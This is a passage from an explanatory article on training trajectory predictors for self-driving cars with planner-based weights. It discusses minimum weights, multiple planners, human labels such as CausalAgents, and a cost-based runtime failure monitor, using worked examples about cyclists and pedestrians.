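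| Detecting failures while driving | Needs a cost that includes him | Warns after they step out | Warns after she steps out |

### A minimum weight for every agent

The simplest safeguard is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every weight:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\lambda + w_n)\log q_\theta(y_n \mid x) = \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(y_n \mid x) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\log q_\theta(y_n \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is a mixture of ordinary likelihood and planner-weighted likelihood. For this kind of training, setting a minimum weight is therefore equivalent to mixing the two objectives, as Donti and colleagues advise.

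A small minimum may be enough. Take again the crude predictor that gives every pedestrian the same chance of stepping into the road, although the true figure is 30% for those ahead of the car and 10% for the far more numerous ones behind. If those ahead have a weight of 1, the prediction depends on the weight of those behind as follows:

| Weight of pedestrians behind | Predicted chance of stepping out |
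|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 1 | 12% |

A minimum weight of 0.01 hardly affects predictions for the pedestrians ahead, even in a model too simple to distinguish them from those behind, but it also does little to improve predictions for those behind. A larger network could fit both groups, and any positive weight would then let it learn about the pedestrians behind, given enough training. A small minimum is therefore most useful in larger networks, where it also reduces accuracy for the pedestrians ahead the least. In a small network, developers have to choose between accuracy for agents that affect the current plan and accuracy for those that might affect a later one.

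In experiments, DiffStack's forecasts had very poor probabilities without a likelihood term, which supports keeping one. *FocalAD* (2025) describes a similar mixture for an end-to-end system. It keeps the standard prediction loss and adds a second loss for a few neighbours that seem to influence the ego vehicle's decisions most. The other agents have lower priority but stay in the training.

### Other planners and other routes

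Engineers could also calculate each agent's weight with several planners and use the highest. An agent would then have zero weight only if every planner ignored it. Cong and Luong's experiments suggest that planners differ enough for this to matter, since the same change in detections often helped one driving system and harmed another.

The protection from using several planners depends on their making different mistakes. If each of three planners had an independent 10% chance of wrongly ignoring cyclists, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If they all followed the same faulty specification, that chance would still be 10%. Planners from a single company probably share many assumptions, perhaps including some about pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

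An easier variant would run the same planner with different routes. Making it plan a right turn in a recording where the car drove straight on would show whether a cyclist beside the car could affect the plan. This would cover cyclists that the planner ignores only because of the recorded route, but not those it discards even when turning. McAllister and colleagues trained only on data from an expert driver, and they similarly expect that adding data from worse drivers would cover more situations.

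### Human drivers and human labels

A cost function learned from human driving can reflect caution around road users whom the planner ignores. If people leave extra room for cyclists, their recorded paths show it. But when a driver checks a mirror and finds the lane clear, the check does not change the path, so the method cannot learn that it was important. The cost is also limited to the features that engineers choose. Ivanovic and Pavone's cost uses the same distance terms for every type of agent, so it cannot represent special caution around cyclists, and it is sensitive only to the nearest agent.

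Human labels can record influences that a formula leaves out. CausalAgents counts an agent as relevant if any of the five labellers marked it, because the researchers preferred including an irrelevant agent to missing a relevant one. Even so, only 13% of agents were relevant on average. Their average distance from the self-driving car was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

Roelofs and colleagues tested predictors by deleting every agent that no labeller had marked and measuring how much the minADE for the self-driving car's path changed in each scene, whether for better or worse. The average change was 25% to 38% of the original average minADE, depending on the predictor. Most scenes changed little, but a few changed by more than a metre. The predictors were sometimes relying on agents that people considered irrelevant. In some scenes, deleting those agents made a predictor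 forecast paths that broke the rules of the road, which suggests that it had been using other vehicles to infer where the road was. These results are a reason to be especially cautious about attention weights, because a network trained to imitate a planner may attend to agents that do not influence the planner. Jost and colleagues also found that the agents a model relies on vary considerably between training runs.

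The researchers suggest using the labels to check automatic measures of importance. For counterfactual weights, an engineer could review each agent that people marked as important but that has a weight of zero. This would probably show if a planner ignores cyclists.

The labels have gaps too. If the first car in a queue brakes, the effect may pass down the queue to the self-driving car, but the instructions did not ask people to follow such chains. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises this omission. It also points out that people judged agents individually, while the benchmark deletes them in groups, so the results can misrepresent how robust a predictor is. Finally, the labels cover only what influenced the car in the recording, so a cyclist who rode steadily may have no label, although he would have mattered if the car had turned.

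The labels also cover only Waymo's validation data, and Jost and colleagues consider large training sets too laborious to label. Labels are therefore more practical for checking the weights than for replacing them.

### Detecting failures while driving

The last safeguard accepts that some predictions will be wrong and tries to notice in time. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a monitor that raises an alarm when an error makes the car's situation worse than predicted:

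1. The predictor samples $M$ futures for each agent.
2. The monitor calculates the planning cost of each future at each coming time step.
3. When that time arrives, it calculates the actual cost from the observed positions.
4. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as $M-n$ of the predicted costs, where the engineer chooses $n$.

If the predictor expects a driver to stay in his lane and he instead turns away from the ego vehicle's lane, the prediction is wrong but the cost falls, so the alarm doesn't go off. It does go off if he turns into the ego vehicle's lane, because the cost rises.

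The method's guarantee is limited. Suppose an anomaly is an actual cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. If the monitor draws 59 samples from that distribution and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of them, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. But the guaranteed limits on false alarms and missed anomalies always add up to 100%, so the same settings guarantee only that the monitor misses no more than 95% of anomalies.

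Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,568 prediction periods from nuPlan, which they labelled by hand without looking at the planning costs. At its best setting, the monitor, which takes planning cost into account, had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and missed 7.9% of the harmful errors. A monitor based only on the likelihood of the observed paths had a false-alarm rate of 45.9% and missed 24.5% of the harmful errors.

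However, harmful errors occurred in only 3.5% of the periods. The monitor would have caught about 83 of 90 harmful errors, but more than two thirds of its alarms, about 208, would have been false. That might be acceptable if an alarm makes the car plan again, but not if it triggers hard braking.

If the monitor uses the planner's cost, it misses any road user whom that cost leaves out. For example, if the cost leaves out a cyclist beside the car, it does not rise when he swerves, and the monitor raises no alarm. A regret-based detector, like the one *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) proposes, would have the same problem if its utility function left him out.

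Farid and colleagues' method works with any cost that is higher in worse situations, so engineers can give the monitor its own cost that includes every nearby road user. The researchers did something similar for recordings of human drivers, whose true costs they did not know, by using only distance and time-to-collision. The monitor flagged about 5% to 6% of the recorded periods, compared with 58.5% for the likelihood-based monitor. In one flagged scene, the predictor predicted that a pedestrian at a crosswalk would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car.

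Used this way, the monitor can find neglected road users in recordings before a new planner has to rely on predictions about them. Engineers could add the flagged scenes to the training data with a fixed weight, whether or not the current planner reacts to them. On the road, even a separate cost gives a warning only after it starts to rise, and by then the cyclist may already be in front of the car.
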